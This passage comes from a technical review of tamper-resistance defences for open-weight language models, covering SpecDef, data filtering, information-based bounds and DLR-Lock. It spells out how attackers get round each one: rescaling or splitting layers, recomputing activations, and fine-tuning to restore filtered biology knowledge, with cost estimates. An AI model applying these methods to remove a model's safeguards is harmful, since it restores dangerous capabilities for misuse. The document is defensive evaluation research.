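| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 40 to 293 | 25% to 67% | 16% to 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LoRA | 193 to 580 | 26% to 67% | 0% to 26% |

Each range spans the learning rates, and each value is an average over the runs. Random guessing scores 25% on the biology questions, so the first-row models that ended at 19% to 22% did no better than chance. At α = 10,000 all of those runs had diverged, most by step 10.

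These results show training breaking down, with a hint of slow learning only at the weakest deformation and lowest learning rate. Rosati and colleagues report 176 ± 288 steps there, which fits two runs that ended at step 10 and one that continued to step 510. The tables therefore show that the usual settings fail against SpecDef, but they do not measure how many steps or how much data and compute a successful attack would need. Each failed run takes the attacker only a few steps.

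Weaker deformations sometimes helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended Llama model needed 293 steps to pass 60% on harmful answers. With α = 1,000, the runs averaged 33 steps and ended at 67%. GPT-OSS-20B went from 580 steps to 16, also ending at 67%. In both cases, perplexity doubled in at least one run, so some of these models had lost general ability. A model with that much damage can still write harmful text, however.

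Rosati and colleagues expected some acceleration because a deformed model has larger gradients, and they intend SpecDef to be used only with α high enough to make training diverge. They find this value by trial, so it may be too low for an attack they did not try. On harmful answers, an α of 10,000 was too low at the lowest learning rate, where the average final score was 62%. At an α of one million, every run diverged and the scores fell to between 2% and 4%.

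They also tested SpecDef on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training with a technique called ESD had cut the number of test images with nudity from all 205 to 32. After LoRA fine-tuning, the number was about 119 with ESD alone, about 62 with IMMA, an earlier immunization method for image models, and zero with SpecDef at α = 10,000. Zero is well below the 32 from before the attack, which suggests that the attacked model had stopped producing normal pictures. When the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style, models protected with ESD alone or with IMMA recovered it within 10 epochs, while the SpecDef model's images still did not resemble his paintings after 50.

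Optimizers that estimate curvature ought to be the natural answer to a defence based on curvature, since they can take small steps in steep directions and long ones in shallow directions. With exact curvature, the two-weight example takes one step. Practical optimizers only approximate it, and Rosati and colleagues tested three of them at three learning rates each:

- Sophia diverged in every run at α = 1,000, within about 13 steps.
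- AdaHessian lasted longer at its lowest learning rate but diverged in every run at α = 10,000.
- Muon, the most successful, did not diverge at α = 1,000 and even did better than on the undefended model, reaching the target after 140 steps on average instead of 316 at its best learning rate. It diverged in every run at α = 100,000.

They conclude that curvature-aware optimizers do not get around SpecDef, and the evidence supports this for the three approximations and the settings they tried. They also tried simple rescaling and lower-precision weights, but report no numbers because both immediately made the model numerically unstable.

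### How the price grows

Rosati and colleagues prove two theorems about the limits of the defence. One shows that a developer can raise the largest curvature without limit, while leaving the outputs unchanged, only by changing the weight matrices. The theorem assumes that the training data have bounded size and that the network's activation functions, together with their first two derivatives, magnify differences little or not at all. The data and activations therefore contribute factors of limited size, so only the weights can supply an unlimited one. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to modern language models under mild extra conditions on attention and normalization layers.

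The assumptions are reasonable, but the theorem is about unlimited control of curvature. It doesn't exclude a modest slowdown by other means, and it doesn't cover defences that remove knowledge from a model. Rosati and colleagues make the broader claim that the limit applies to any method that maximizes the time harmful training needs to converge, but this also depends on their informal argument against alternatives such as increasing the distance from the solution.

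The other theorem gives the price of reversal. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. An attacker can obtain a model with the same outputs in which no weight matrix has a singular value above

M^(1/k)

by using at most k times as many layers. If M is one million, a model about six times as large brings it down to 10.

| Defender's M | Left at k = 2 | Left at k = 3 | Left at k = 6 | k needed to reach 10 |
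|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 12 |

To bring M down to a value s that training can tolerate, the attacker needs k = log M / log s. If the developer makes M a million times larger, from one million to one trillion, the attacker's model only doubles in size, from six to twelve times the original.

This theorem again gives a sufficient condition, which is the right kind of result for showing that a defence is weak. That requires only an upper bound on the resources an attacker needs, since an attack that needs fewer would weaken the defence further. Such a bound exists for SpecDef as published. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can recombine the layers SpecDef separates, and they did not try to hide the change, so reversing it directly takes almost no compute.

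The theorem bounds only singular values, so whether fast training returns has to be tested by experiment. On the Llama model with a single deformed layer, the attack worked whenever the remaining multiplier, α^(1/k), was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. With α at one billion, k = 4 was enough, and the model then relearned the biology in 30 steps. If the deformed matrix had 4,096 rows and columns, using k = 4 added about 50 million weights, less than 1% of the model.

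Deforming every layer forces the attacker to enlarge the model more. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters that normally loses its refusals in 10 steps. SpecDef enlarged it to 876 million parameters. The attacker then had to enlarge it again, by about 4 times for α = 100,000, 6 times for α = 1,000,000 and 10 times for α = 10,000,000, which is faster than logarithmic growth in α. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderate singular values in many layers multiply one another, so the attacker has to reduce those in each layer further.

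Three values on one small model cannot establish a different law, and memory use and time per step rose by less than the factor of ten suggests. In the last case, the enlarged model had 4.99 billion parameters, only 5.7 times as many as before the attack, because some layers were not enlarged. Memory use grew from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. At that speed, a hundred steps would take about 12 minutes.

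The developer also cannot raise M past about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the limit of the 32-bit numbers that most training software can handle. An attacker who needs singular values of 10 or less therefore never needs a k above 39, and one who needs 2 or less never needs a k above 128. By the estimate in an earlier section, pretraining a replacement for the *Deep Ignorance* model costs about 380 times as much as one 10,000-step attack. If an attack's cost grows in proportion to the size of the model, this attack would stay well below the cost ceiling even with the largest deformation.

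### Accidents and informed attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a *safety regime* from a *security regime*. In the safety regime, the defence is meant to prevent accidents, and nobody is trying to defeat it. A company might weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary data, or train it with rewards that teach it unsafe shortcuts. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skill and money try to defeat the defence. Rosati and colleagues recommend convergence-rate control only for the safety regime. They say that even requiring a large training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or few resources, and not a state.

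The distinction helps describe what a guarantee covers, but open weights make it hard to keep the settings separate, because one skilled person can publish an unlocked copy for everyone else. For anyone with harmful intentions, the safety regime lasts only until somebody in the security regime unlocks the model and shares it.

The argument for SpecDef is stronger for people who remove a model's refusals by accident, because they have no reason to look for an unlocked copy. A company fine-tuning a strongly deformed model on ordinary data would see training collapse within a few steps and know something was wrong. But it would still need a fine-tuned model, and would probably switch to an open model without the protection. A developer would gain more from a defence that allowed harmless fine-tuning and preserved the model's refusals.

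### Steep only for some data

SpecDef makes training unstable for all data, and Rosati and colleagues suggest tying the steep directions to particular kinds of data instead. In their theorem about the Hessian, this could happen through the factors A and C, which depend on the training examples. If the stretched directions of B line up with harmful examples and not with harmless ones, the cosines are large for the attacker and close to zero for harmless users, who could then train at normal learning rates.

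Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues published *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* on this topic in July 2026. The October paper on information content, by Rosati and colleagues, describes both it and the SpecDef paper as studies of function-preserving changes to curvature, with convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". The guarantees therefore depend on how the attacker trains, and the description does not call them a lower bound on the number of steps.

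A finite-sample guarantee means that something measured on a limited number of examples also holds, with a stated probability, for new examples from the same source. A developer with a thousand harmful texts could use one to make a claim about similar texts they have never seen. The guarantee would not automatically cover an attacker who trains on something else, as Łucki and colleagues did when they restored hazardous knowledge with ten unrelated examples.

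Whether the limit on SpecDef also applies to the newer method depends on how that method produces its curvature. The theorem on undoing the deformation involves only the weight matrices, not the data. If harmful training is unstable because some singular values are enormous, an attacker can reduce them with the same amount of work, whatever data the developer targeted. If the method instead aligns singular values of ordinary size with harmful data, there are no enormous values to reduce. An attacker may still rewrite the model in other ways before training, so a robust guarantee would have to cover those rewrites too.

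Nguyen and colleagues pursue the same goal experimentally. They combine high curvature with *plateaus*, flat regions where gradients are very small, and use bounds to estimate the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values with little compute. They report that open-weight models strongly resist harmful fine-tuning, and relearning after unlearning, while remaining largely trainable for other uses. Rosati and colleagues had doubted that flat regions could impede an attacker, since a flatter loss permits larger steps.

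## Removing knowledge so that the attacker must supply it

Developers who rescale weights or train against simulated attacks usually start with a model that has already learned from the dangerous material. They can instead leave that material out of the training data. An attacker then has to find the facts and train them in, and cannot revive hidden ones, as Łucki and colleagues did with unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this idea. Their fine-tuning budget was the earlier example of how to measure the resources an attack needs.

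### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 biology papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had marked as close to weapons-relevant knowledge. They listed 6,178 technical terms typical of such papers and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In a test on labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, this rule flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

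They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and worked instructions. Their *strong filter* dropped every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the first phase and 9% in the last. Their *weak filter* did the same in the first phase, but in the last phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents, and the filter removed only about 5% of documents. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens. Even a filter that used the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the training compute.

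### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Three other language models got 405 of the 1,273 questions right when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and called the remaining 868 the robust set. They also ran a *cloze* version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Its answer is the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

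| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, robust set | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% | 45% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% | 45% |

After correction for guessing, the share of robust questions the models could answer fell from about 24% to 12% or 13%. On the cloze version, the strong filter reduced the score to chance. Average scores on four general benchmarks barely changed with the strong filter and rose by about two points with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may still change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

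The unfiltered model did not know much biology either. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more data, scores 65% on the robust set, which corresponds to knowing about half the answers. An attacker would need to raise the score by only eight or nine points to cancel the filter's effect on this test. The experiment cannot show how long a filter would delay an attacker who wanted a much more capable model.

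### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Filtering was compared with *circuit breaking*, a defence applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small add-ons that scramble the model's internal activations on harmful text and preserve them on ordinary text. A second version added training against artificial disturbances of those activations. Before fine-tuning, both versions did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze test.

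O'Brien and colleagues then attacked each model with four fine-tuning runs, two on all the weights and two with LoRA. They trained on the same collection of papers they had used to build the filter, which favoured the attacker because it included the papers behind the benchmark's questions. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the models with circuit breaking withstood. Their curves show the average of the four runs, but an attacker would keep the best run.

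The test with harmless data is better evidence that the knowledge was really absent. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for very little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the compute for one such attack costs about $50. They take the reported 17 hours on two processors to be the total for all four runs, whereas the earlier estimate of $184 took it to be the time for a single run. Their reading fits better with the 8.6 GPU-hours calculated from the number of operations. They also say that 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance, which O'Brien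 and colleagues do not claim.

How well filtering protects a model therefore depends mainly on the price of data. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of over $200,000 for producing the WMDP datasets and tests, and infer that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That total includes writing and checking exam questions, which an attacker could skip, and the papers came from a public archive. Dangerous material may be much harder to assemble than these proxy papers, though. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the effort put into a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

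### Where filtering does not help

Filtering does not stop a model from using a relevant passage in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, but filtered models with circuit breaking did not. When the attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

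The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, using papers that another language model had rewritten with errors. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions but often raised scores on the other tests. They suspect that even false biology text familiarised the models with the subject and helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of behaviour. They tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They hypothesize that filtering works better on scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a willingness to comply does not depend on any particular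 fact.

### Measuring what a model does not know

Rosati and colleagues show in their paper on information content that even if filtering left nothing from the excluded documents in the released weights, an attacker would not necessarily need many training steps.

They measure information with *mutual information*, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the right answer to a question and Z is the model's output, then

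I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y before seeing the output Z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a question with two equally likely answers, H(Y) is one bit. An output that always gives the right answer leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. If the output is the same whatever the answer, the mutual information is zero.

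For a data filter, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the excluded documents and the released weights. If the harmful documents are a random sample drawn independently of the rest, and training never uses them, this quantity is exactly zero. The weights then contain no information about those particular documents, but the model may still have learned much of the same subject from the harmless text.

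One measure of unlearning is the mutual information between the right answers and the model's internal representation. If it is zero, no method of reading the representation can do better than guessing from how common each answer is. This is a much stronger condition than a low benchmark score.

### Zero information and one step

The one-weight model a·x from an earlier section, which the attacker wants to output its input x, satisfies both conditions but does not resist fine-tuning. Released with a = 0, it always outputs 0, which contains no information about the right answer. Yet one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 makes it always right.

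To fit the example to data filtering, Rosati and colleagues add a second weight v, which the model uses for its ordinary tasks. The developer trains only v, and only on harmless data, so the released weights are independent of the harmful data. The attacker's single step changes a without affecting v. Any lower bound on the attacker's steps that is based only on information and covers this model and this attack can therefore be at most one step.

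A large language model with broad knowledge of biology may need only a little training to learn a specialized topic, if it already represents the relevant concepts and only has to connect them. This would be similar to the toy model, in which the input x is already the answer and the model only has to pass it on. The toy model may still be too simple to tell us about language models, and experiments on real models are needed to find out how far the similarity holds.

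The attacker did have to supply an example showing whether a should be 1 or −1. Similarly, the attacker must supply about 66 bits to teach the model the random 20-digit number from an earlier section. But 66 bits fit in one line of text, which a model can memorise in a few steps. A lack of information can therefore guarantee that the attacker needs a minimum amount of data without guaranteeing much work.

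### Rewriting changes the speed but not the information

Rosati and colleagues also give a more general argument, which applies to models that are harder to train than this one. A function-preserving rewriting leaves every output the same, so it leaves the information in those outputs the same too. Because the rewriting is reversible, it cannot change the information in the weights either. A bound calculated only from information must therefore be identical for all the rewritten versions of a model, and it must hold for the one that trains fastest:

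B ≤ the smallest hitting time among all the rewritten versions

The two-weight model a·b·x shows how much the versions can differ. If the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, and the attacker uses a learning rate of 0.01, reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.005 takes about 150 steps. If the attacker first divides a by 10 and multiplies b by 10, the weights become 0 and 10, and every output is still 0. The first step then changes a to 0.1, which makes the product exactly 1, the target. An information-only bound that allows for this rewriting can therefore be no higher than one step, instead of about 150.

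If the same model is released with both weights at zero, it also outputs zero for every input, but it never learns by gradient descent. An unlearning method that only pushes the outputs to zero could end at either release. Which one it reaches greatly affects this attack, even though the information in the model is the same.

Rosati and colleagues show that the order of training also matters. In a simple example, a single weight starts at zero and trains at a learning rate of 0.1, first on one harmful example, whose right answer is 1 or −1, and then on many harmless examples, whose right answer is 0. The harmful example moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, and each harmless example then shrinks it by a tenth. After 50 harmless examples, the weight is only about 0.0005 from zero and the model appears to have lost the harmful answer. But the weight's sign still matches that answer, so it contains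 the full one bit of information.

An attacker who trains this model at a learning rate of 0.01 needs 230 steps to reach a loss of 0.005, the same number as for a model that never saw the harmful example. If the harmful example had come last in training, the attack would take 219 steps. One bit of information therefore saves the attacker between zero and 11 steps here, depending only on when the model acquired it.

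A useful guarantee could still combine information with other assumptions, such as the cap on progress per step from an earlier section.

### The re-test of the filtered model

They then applied the argument to the strong-filter and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. In parts of these models, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged but changes how quickly each matrix learns. This rescaling takes one pass over those weights and needs no data.

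The attack trained all the weights with plain gradient descent on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio, four questions per step, in a single pass of 293 steps. Another 100 questions were used for testing. Each number below is an average of three runs that saw the training questions in different orders, except in the last column, which gives a median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
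|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After the rewriting, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text. A modest difference in optimization steps between two released models is therefore poor evidence that one lacks knowledge, unless someone has checked how simple rewritings affect both.

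However, the supplement's four conditions omit the one that matters most for comparing the defences, a sped-up version of the unfiltered model. By the paper's own argument, an attacker would use the fastest version of each model, but Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and not the unfiltered one. If the same kind of rewriting brought the unfiltered model to 60% in 75 steps, filtering would still give some protection. The slowed version of the unfiltered model does not help with this comparison, because no attacker would choose it.

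The held-out scores are also hard to interpret. The remaining gap, 60.0% versus 54.0%, is six questions out of 100. A score on 100 questions has a sampling error of about five percentage points, and averaging three runs does not remove it because all three used the same questions. The scores are therefore too imprecise to determine whether the rewriting closed the gap or left a real difference.

The re-test raises another doubt because it used the whole benchmark, including the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered model scored about 40% on all the questions before any attack, and after the attack the released version scored 45%, roughly what the longest-answer rule achieves. Some of what the models learned in 293 steps may have been how the exam is written rather than biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers and also tested their models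 with the robust and cloze questions, so their experiment measured something different.

It was also much longer, at 10,000 steps compared with 293 in the re-test. The re-test shows that an advantage in the first few hundred steps can depend on how the weights are scaled. It doesn't show what happens later, when a lack of knowledge might matter more than the speed of learning.

Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the earlier resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", and that filtering may provide little or no resistance once this is accounted for. Later they restrict the conclusion to "these runs and budget" and say that their result limits what information can certify, without denying that filtering is useful. Their experiment supports only this narrower conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues had already acknowledged that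 attacks they had not tried would probably extract more from their models.

### How much relearning other teams needed

Other experiments measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing whole documents, and also removing only the medical words and phrases within each document. With only the words and phrases removed, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

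These ratios describe how much the model missed in pretraining, and an attacker can need far less training to recover it. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model unlearned with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. For each model, they chose the learning rate that let the attacker finish fastest, which is fairer to the attacker than one fixed rate. They did not try rewriting the weights. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up.

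Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, their method takes one step that raises the loss on some of the medical documents the filter removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about one billion parameters, the averages were:

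| Defence | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from 3 times the tokens at 113 million parameters to 20 times at about one billion. Loss on general text was nearly the same as the unfiltered model's, but performance on biology questions fell somewhat.

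Even after a twentyfold gain, the attack needs little compute, because the starting point was very low. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training this model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is 23 seconds of computing at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured on an H100, compared with about one second for the attack when document filtering is the only defense.

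The 0.10 million tokens is also 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues report their models resisting. The experiments differ in subject, model size and measure, so the comparison does not show that either result is wrong. A model may recover its ability to predict the wording of medical papers long before it recovers its ability to answer questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi found that their suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones after fine-tuning well beyond the point where the text loss had recovered.

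Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, while predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or $47 to $79 of H100 time.

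The compute needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, from at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 650 million parameters. Every model had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger protein models needed a greater share of their pretraining to recover. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. Developers therefore have no settled trend for predicting the resistance of a much larger model from small ones.

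Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the removed sequences. Their $79 figure therefore omits the cost of obtaining the data, which filtering is meant to raise.

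## Making every training step more expensive

Defences that slow learning tend to lose their effect when the attacker keeps training. When Zloczower and colleagues continued their attack on a Llama model at the highest learning rate they tried, every defended copy ended within 0.013 of the undefended copy's harmfulness score. In May 2026 Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple proposed making each step more demanding instead of increasing the number of steps. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces parts of a finished model with networks that compute nearly the same thing but take far more memory and time to train. Every training step requires the extra memory and time for as long as those parts stay in the model.

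### What counts as a lock

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues introduced the term *model locking* in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a workshop paper on an early version of SpecDef. They wanted to make training too slow and unstable to converge on any task. Sakamoto and colleagues instead define locking by the attacker's cost, which an earlier section introduced as a minimum over strategies. Let f be the original model and g the published one. C_T(g → p) is the fewest GPU-hours, including trial runs, that any feasible strategy needs to bring g to performance level p on task T.

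The developer has locked the model with *locking factor* K (which the paper writes as κ) and tolerance ε if two conditions hold:

loss of g < loss of f + ε, on every downstream task

C_T(g → p) ≥ K × C_T(f → p), for every task T and level p

If adapting the original takes 2 GPU-hours and K is 10, every strategy for adapting the locked model must take at least 20 GPU-hours. The developer's compute doesn't count, because the developer spends it only once. The attacker knows how the lock works and lacks only some private information, such as the data used to build it.

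Because K is a minimum over attack strategies, one strategy that needs few resources is enough to lower it. Other papers restrict in advance which attacks they consider. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes releases in which the provider freezes or encrypts a small safety-critical part of the model. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain that part, on the grounds that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Under Sakamoto and colleagues' definition, a developer would have to measure those attacks before excluding them.

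### Searching for weights that resist training

Sakamoto and colleagues first considered changing only the weights. A developer can do this by hand, for example by multiplying one weight matrix by a number a and dividing the next by a. For a small matrix problem, they prove that this makes the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, grow at least as fast as a⁴. With a = 100, plain gradient descent stalled or diverged at every learning rate they tried, but Adam still converged. An attacker can also compare the sizes of the two matrices and rebalance them with almost no compute.

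A developer could instead search for resistant weights by training, so that no simple rule describes the change. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that this defeats itself, since the developer must use gradient descent to find weights that gradient descent cannot easily change, and the attacker has the same gradients. They tested the idea on a two-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The search looked for new weights that minimise

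(change in the outputs) − λ × Ω

Ω was either the squared distance from the original weights or the total curvature of the loss. The experiments covered 29 values of λ and three learning rates. No run reached a large Ω while keeping the outputs intact, although rescaling by hand does so. Limiting the curvature penalty to one layer, or to a random 10% or 50% of the weights, did not help.

The experiment shows that gradient descent can miss such weights even when they exist. But it covers only one tiny network and one simple optimizer, and neither version of Ω measures how long fine-tuning takes. Sakamoto and colleagues reason that a search which fails at these easier goals would probably fail at the real one. That is plausible, but the two-weight model a·b·x is a counterexample to it as a general rule. If the model is released with a = 0 and b = 1, it always outputs zero, and the attacker's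 gradient is −b for a and −a for b. A developer can shrink that gradient by running gradient descent on ½(a² + b²), which reaches a = b = 0 in one step at a learning rate of 1. The outputs stay the same throughout, and plain gradient descent cannot leave that point.

SOPHON and TAR also used gradient descent to find weights that slowed some attacks. They had more freedom, because they could change the model's behaviour on restricted data, while the MNIST search had to preserve every output. The developer can also run a much longer search than the attacker. The argument that this approach is self-defeating is therefore a good reason to expect difficulty, but results from one MNIST network cannot show that the approach is hopeless for large models.

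### Why training needs more memory

Running a model allows each layer's result to overwrite the previous one, but training has to keep these results for the backward pass. Splitting the same computation across many more layers therefore increases the memory needed for training but not for running the model.

DLR-Lock applies this to transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer alternates attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, with MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The MLP blocks in Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, widen the d numbers that represent a token to d_ff numbers and narrow them again. They use three matrices with 3·d·d_ff weights in total. Sakamoto and colleagues replace each MLP block with a chain of L thin layers, each of which computes

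h_new = h + α × U·σ(V·norm(h))

Here norm rescales h to a standard size, V reduces its d numbers to r, σ is a simple nonlinear function, U expands the result back to d numbers, and α is a learned scale. A thin layer has about 2·d·r weights, so keeping the total number of weights unchanged requires L = 3·d_ff / (2r). With d = 4,096, d_ff = 12,288 and r = 64, one block becomes 288 thin layers. The normalization also makes the extra memory harder to avoid, because its slope depends on all d numbers in h. An attacker who freezes the thin layers and trains only the rest of the model still has to store those numbers or recompute them.

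The developer builds the chains by distillation, first training each one separately to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaces. After this step in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the errors of 28 replaced blocks added up, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.5 to 182. The developer then freezes the rest of the model and trains all the chains together to match the original's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely next tokens. This joint training lowered perplexity to 23.4, and running it three times as long restored the original 21.5.

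### From memory to a locking factor

Suppose a graphics processor has memory M, the weights and optimizer take up M_fixed, and each training token needs another m. The largest batch that fits is

B = (M − M_fixed) / m

An attacker who has to process T tokens, at a speed proportional to B, needs time proportional to T/B. For each block, the original model stores about a + d_ff numbers per token, where a is the share of attention, and the locked model stores about a + d·L. Up to a constant factor, this gives

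K ≥ (a + d·L) / (a + d_ff)

In the example, d·L is about 1.18 million and d_ff is 12,288. If attention takes little memory, the ratio is 96, or 1.5 × d/r. Sakamoto and colleagues state the result as K growing at least in proportion to d/r, which is 64 here.

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The attacker keeps every intermediate result in memory.
- Both models need the same number of tokens to reach the target.
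- Speed is proportional to batch size.
- The MLP blocks account for most of the memory. If attention used ten times as much as the original MLP blocks, the ratio would fall from 96 to about 10.

The assumption about speed is doubtful because the locked model does about the same arithmetic per token as the original. Once a batch is large enough to keep the chip fully busy, splitting it into smaller pieces adds little time.

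The assumption about memory matters more, since attackers can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. They then do 4/3 times as much arithmetic instead of using 64 times as many GPU-hours. Sakamoto and colleagues say their theorem does not cover attacks that use recomputation. In the terms of Rosati and colleagues, the theorem gives at most an attack-relative guarantee. Since K is defined by the strategy that uses the fewest resources, the theorem does not prove any lower limit on K.

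### What a locked step takes

Sakamoto and colleagues timed the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, using batches of 8,192 tokens. Without recomputation, the locked model ran out of memory. The table gives its results with recomputation.

| | Original | Locked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing text, ordinary software | 60 ms | 694 ms | 11.6 |
| One training step, ordinary software | 221 ms | 5,330 ms | 24.1 |
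| Processing text, optimised software | 53 ms | 105 ms | 2.0 |
| One training step, optimised software | 190 ms | 998 ms | 5.3 |
| Peak memory in training | 37.6 GB | 31.8 GB | 0.84 |

The memory barrier disappears once the attacker recomputes, and in this test the locked model even uses less memory than the original. Training is still slower. The arithmetic alone accounts for only a factor of 4/3, so most of the slowdown comes from software and hardware running many small operations inefficiently.

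Sakamoto and colleagues wrote special code to speed up the forward calculation, but not the backward one. They argue that the backward calculation is harder to optimise because it cannot simply pass one result down the chain. A skilled attacker might still train faster than they did, and one person could do that work for everyone. A locking factor measured in GPU-hours can therefore fall after release even if the weights and the attack stay the same.

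If the two training ratios carried over to the 10,000-step *Deep Ignorance* attack, its cost would rise from $184 to between about $970 and $4,400. Removing refusals would still take very little time. Qi and colleagues needed as few as five steps, which take 27 seconds at the slowest rate in the table.

### How much ability the locked models kept

Among the locked Qwen3 models, the larger ones lost more general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 55.4% to 48.5% at 1.7 billion and from 73.0% to 58.1% at 8 billion. After correction for guessing, the largest model's score fell from about 64% to about 44%, a larger loss than TAR caused in its biosecurity test.

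Sakamoto and colleagues offer two explanations. They distilled models of every size on the same number of tokens, which gave the large model relatively little training, and they didn't have the data Alibaba used to train Qwen3. To remove the mismatch in data, they pretrained three models on 140 billion tokens each and locked them using the same text. Locking changed these models' benchmark scores by at most 2.9 points. But the models scored about 25% on MMLU before locking, no better than guessing, so their MMLU scores could not show a loss of knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that a capable model with 8 billion parameters keeps most of its ability after DLR-Lock.

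### How much longer fine-tuning takes

The locked models also learned less from each token. On Wikipedia text, the locked 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach the locked model's best loss, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 10 times as many. Neither locked model matched the original's best loss. Including recomputation, they needed about 6.4 and 13.3 times as many operations, and with ordinary software they took 109 and 189 times as long.

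For the models that Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained themselves, the ratios were lower and varied by task:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens, 0.6B | Tokens, 1.7B | Tokens, 8B | Time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
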